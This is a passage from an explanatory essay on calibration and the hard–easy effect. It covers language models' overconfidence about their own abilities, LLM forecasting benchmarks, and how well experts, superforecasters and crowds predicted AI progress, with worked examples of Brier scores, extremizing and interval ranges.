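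The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be large at the limit of its ability. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a November test in which a frontier model estimated its chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its mean stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Every stated probability was at least 50%, so a large overconfidence score was inevitable on a set this hard.

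| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's Brier score was .351, worse than the .25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Its ranking was still useful, since the solved conjecture had the higher probability in about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture.

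### Causes specific to models

Developers first train a model to predict text and then tune it to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after this tuning. On multiple-choice questions, tuning raised accuracy by about 4 points on average, but it also raised calibration error by 13. Formatting the questions as a chat added almost 3 more points of calibration error.

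They also showed each tuned model the same answer in two ways, as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. When asked for a percentage, the models were on average 18 points more confident if the answer appeared to be their own. The difference was 11 points for GPT-5.2. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

Neither cause obviously depends on difficulty. If tuning raised confidence equally on all questions, the model would become overconfident on some easier sets where it wasn't before, but the slope would stay the same. But confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a large rise leaves less room for it to vary between hard and easy questions.

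Training models to reason could improve or worsen their calibration. Developers often reward a reasoning model only for a correct final answer, so they penalize a confident error no more than a cautious one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that such training can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves. The reasoning models' good results on LifeEval show that this need not happen on every task.

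### Forecasts of real events

Tests on future events give mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of .227, worse than the .15 to .20 of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) on similar questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) summarises that paper's finding as systematic overconfidence, with most models doing worse than if they had forecast the base rate. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, Prophet Arena, whose makers found the models' calibration impressive. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four frontier models made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration.

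Reasoning does not seem to help on prediction markets as it did on LifeEval. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reasoning versions of models have higher calibration error on these markets, because longer deliberation raises their confidence without adding evidence. On LifeEval, a model that knows roughly how long people live can work out the answer by thinking longer, but this is rarely possible for a one-off future event.

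The best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question.

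These results measure accuracy, and a forecaster can match another's Brier score with worse calibration if its resolution is better. The ForecastBench report gives no calibration figures, and it separates questions by source, not by difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the benchmark adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions. But a test of the hard–easy effect would need mean confidence and accuracy for hard and easy questions separately.

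Even good calibration on ForecastBench's market questions might come from the market price, which the models can see. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published by a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at .994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the benchmark's entrants had scored worse than the price by August 2026, and that none had reliably beaten it. A system that repeats the price will be about as well calibrated as the market, even if its own confidence does not adjust for difficulty.

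## Expert and crowd forecasts of AI progress

Most forecasts of AI progress use the full-range scale. A forecaster who gives a milestone a 10% chance of happening by next December is 90% confident that it won't. A set of such forecasts is hard if the outcome the forecaster considers more likely often doesn't happen.

This kind of difficulty is different from how hard the milestone is to reach. Curing all cancers by next Friday would be extraordinarily hard, but it is easy to forecast because everyone can safely say no. Nobody knows how hard a set of questions is to forecast until the questions resolve, meaning their outcomes are settled. We therefore can't use the hard–easy effect by itself to decide which current forecasts to adjust, because it implies lower confidence if the set turns out to be hard and higher confidence if it turns out to be easy.

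Suppose forecasters give each of 20 AI milestones a 10% chance, and 12 of them happen. The forecasters were on average 90% confident that a milestone would not happen, but they were right about 8 of the 20, or 40%, so their overconfidence score is +50 points. The score is the same whether they ignored difficulty, misjudged the pace of AI or had bad luck.

Bad luck could still produce this result, because AI milestones often depend on the same thing. If the milestones were independent and each had a 10% chance, 12 or more would happen about once in 17 million tries. But suppose that all 20 depend on one technical obstacle that has a one-in-six chance of being overcome. If it is overcome, each milestone has a 60% chance, and otherwise none happens. Each milestone then has a 10% chance overall, so the forecasts are exactly right, but the score will be around +50 one time in six and −10 otherwise.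 The 20 outcomes are close to a single observation, like the hundred tosses of one coin in Dorst's example.

### The 2022 tournament

The best scored evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to four AI results that then occurred:

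| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Mean | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The results themselves set the thresholds, so "yes" was bound to be right, and it would be unfair to read the means as 75% and 90% confidence in "no" with an accuracy of zero. If each figure is the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, and would average 50% in the long run. With four independent questions, such a forecaster would average 24.6% or less about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less about 0.1%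 of the time. The questions were far from independent, though, because advances in language models contributed to all four results. The evidence that both groups underestimated progress is therefore good, but much weaker than these odds suggest.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally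 accurate.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions are easy to forecast, and the hard–easy effect predicts underconfidence on easy sets of questions. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites several studies in which people overestimated small risks. Someone who gives a 1% risk a probability of 10% is 9 percentage points underconfident that the event won't happen. Such underconfidence may have helped the no-change rule to win, but this is an inference, because the institute's summary does not score easy and hard questions separately.

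### Later forecasts

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest began a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical of experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They also expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

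The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The forecasts favored the correct outcome on two of the three questions, with a mean confidence of 65% in the favored outcome, so the overconfidence score is about −2 points. But the mean probability of a rise was 52%, compared with an actual rate of 100%. Three questions are too few to establish anything about the forecasters, but they show that an overconfidence score can be near zero even when forecasts greatly underestimate change.

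Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel have mostly been too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of specialists, superforecasters and the general public. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment, this meant solving 5 of 15 problems.

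In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

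The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions worth $1 million each, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

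Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an unusually fast path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it projected the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

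Crowds on forecasting platforms have also expected too much of technology. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint from a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University, compares about a million forecasts with their outcomes, in 12 fields and on four platforms (Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus). It reports that the forecasts were well calibrated overall, but Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) quotes the team's qualification that some important areas showed systematic errors. Blizovsky's *Tel Aviv University Study* (2026), a Hebrew news report, says the crowds overestimated the probability of events in technology and military conflict and underestimated it in elections. Good calibration across a whole platform therefore does not guarantee good calibration in each field. Technology includes far more than AI, so this result does not contradict the tournament.

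### Overconfidence or a shared underestimate

Separating the two explanations requires data on milestones that forecasters considered likely as well as those they considered unlikely. If forecasters are merely overconfident, milestones given a 10% chance will happen more often than forecast, and those given a 90% chance less often. If they underestimate progress, both kinds will happen more often than forecast, so the forecasters will look overconfident about the unlikely milestones and underconfident about the likely ones.

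The published results fit a shared underestimate better. Most of the large errors about AI capabilities and revenue were in the same direction. In the AI Digest survey, the two risk ratings that forecasters expected to rise did, and so did the one they didn't expect to rise. Todd identifies a plausible common cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old and new trends, and the new one continued. However, most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

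Moore and Healy's theory of confidence shows how reasonable people could make this kind of error. In their model, someone who has just taken a quiz combines an earlier expectation with an impression of how it went:

expected score = a × earlier expectation + (1 − a) × impression

The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose a is 0.4 and someone expected a score of 5 out of 10. If the quiz was easy and the true score is 8, an accurate impression leads to an estimate of 6.8. If the quiz was hard and the true score is 2, the estimate is 3.2. The person underestimates on easy quizzes and overestimates on hard ones, even though they are making the best use of imperfect information.

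A forecaster who expects AI to continue at its old pace, and sees uncertain evidence of a faster one, should likewise move only part of the way toward it. If the faster pace is real, forecasts for many milestones will all be too low. The same reasoning can produce both a hard–easy effect and a shared underestimate, so the two explanations are sometimes compatible. Applying the theory to AI is an inference, because Moore and Healy developed and tested it on quiz scores.

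The choice of questions matters here too, but not quite as it does in a quiz. Someone who writes a question about next year's AI models can't choose it for its surprising answer, and usually picks a milestone that is in doubt because forecasts of near-certainties are uninformative. These questions are hard, but they need not produce overconfidence, since a good forecaster would give many of them probabilities near 50%. Benchmark makers, however, look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark often start near zero, and a forecaster who expects no change can then err only by guessing too low.

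Checking forecasts early can still select for surprises. A question about when something will happen can be settled early only if the event happens early. The 2025 analysis could count the Olympiad question because the gold medal had already been won, but the tournament's question about the date of the first advanced AI is still open. The panel's forecasts for 2026 have the same problem. A model could exceed the forecast of 14% at any time, but nobody could confirm that 14% was too high until the year was over. Early checks therefore find underestimates more easily than overestimates. Comparing representative and selected samples, as Juslin and colleagues did for quizzes, would require drawing AI milestones at random from a defined class, and that class is hard to define.

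### Averaging and extremizing

Averaging forecasts cancels errors in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the rule that continued the trend. A bigger crowd is not always more accurate. In the summer 2026 contest between professional forecasters and AI bots, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while a team of the best ten bots was about level with them.

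Averaging also pulls forecasts towards 50%. Suppose the right odds on an event are 9 to 1, or 90%. Half the forecasters overstate the odds threefold and say 27 to 1, or 96%. The other half understate them threefold and say 3 to 1, or 75%. The mean of all the forecasts is 86%. The two errors are equal in odds, but the upward error changes the probability less because 90% is already close to 100%.

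In 2014 Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave this as one of two reasons to make averages more extreme. The other is that forecasters often hold different pieces of the evidence. Each of them sensibly stays closer to 50% than someone with all the evidence would, and so does the average. To correct for both, they proposed moving the average p away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing:

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

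Here a is a number greater than 1 that sets the strength of the correction. If a is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%, 10% becomes 1.2%, and 50% stays the same.

Extremizing helps when the average forecast is on the right side of 50% but too cautious. On a hard set, it can make forecasts much less accurate. The table below shows the Brier score (lower is better) for 20 milestones with an average forecast of 10%, before and after extremizing with a = 2.

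| Milestones that happen | Brier score at 10% | Brier score at 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | .010 | .000 |
| 1 of 20 | .050 | .049 |
| 2 of 20 | .090 | .098 |
| 12 of 20 | .490 | .586 |

Extremizing the forecasts improves the score only if fewer than about 6% of the milestones happen. If two happen, the original forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and extremizing makes them too low. The original forecasts were already too low if 12 happen, and extremizing lowers them further. The same formula would have turned the tournament experts' 8.6% forecast for the Olympiad gold medal into 0.9%.

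If individual forecasters are overconfident on a hard set of questions, the pull towards 50% is useful and extremizing undoes it. Anyone who chooses the extremizing parameter *a* from past results assumes that new questions will be about as hard as the old ones, and a change in the pace of AI progress can make that assumption false. The link to the hard–easy effect is again an inference from arithmetic, not from a test on AI questions.

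### Ranges for scores and dates

Forecasters often give ranges for benchmark scores, revenue and dates. An 80% range should contain the true value 80% of the time, and ranges that miss too often show overprecision. Moore and Healy distinguish this from overestimation, which is overrating one's own performance or chances, and from overplacement, which is wrongly believing one is better than others.

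Two-choice questions cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure of having picked the right answer is both overestimating their performance and too certain of what they know. Yes-or-no forecasts of AI progress have a similar weakness. Two forecasters might each give a model a 10% chance of scoring above 70% on a benchmark, one with an 80% range from 50% to 70% and the other with an 80% range from 10% to 70%. If the model scores 75%, their yes-or-no forecasts are equally wrong. Only their ranges show that the first forecaster expected nearly the right score but was too certain of it, while the second expected a score that was far too low.

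People's ranges are usually much too narrow. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported in their 1976 review that 20% to 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. Moore and Healy cite studies in which 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. Some ways of asking reduce this overprecision, but none in the studies they reviewed produced ranges that were too wide. The hard–easy effect includes underconfidence on easy sets of questions, so advice based on it does not carry over directly to ranges.

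Respondents to the AI Digest survey could add 80% ranges to their forecasts, and Epoch AI counted how many of these contained the outcome:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
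| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the share in that row may refer to the earlier figure. About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, which is close to 80% and far better than in the older experiments. But the ranges cover only seven outcomes, and one surprise about revenue affected 111 of the ranges. Fewer than 40% of the respondents to each question gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

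The median forecast was far off on the three questions with the lowest shares. This resembles a hard–easy effect, but it is nearly true by definition, because a question with a surprising outcome counts as hard, and a surprising outcome also falls outside people's ranges. The same problem arises when a plot has accuracy on both axes.

Forecasts of dates are even harder to score. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If it happens, the median expert expects it around 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. An arrival in 2030 would fall outside the 50% range of 2039 to 2065 but would not show that the range was too narrow, because half of all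 outcomes should fall outside a well-calibrated 50% range.
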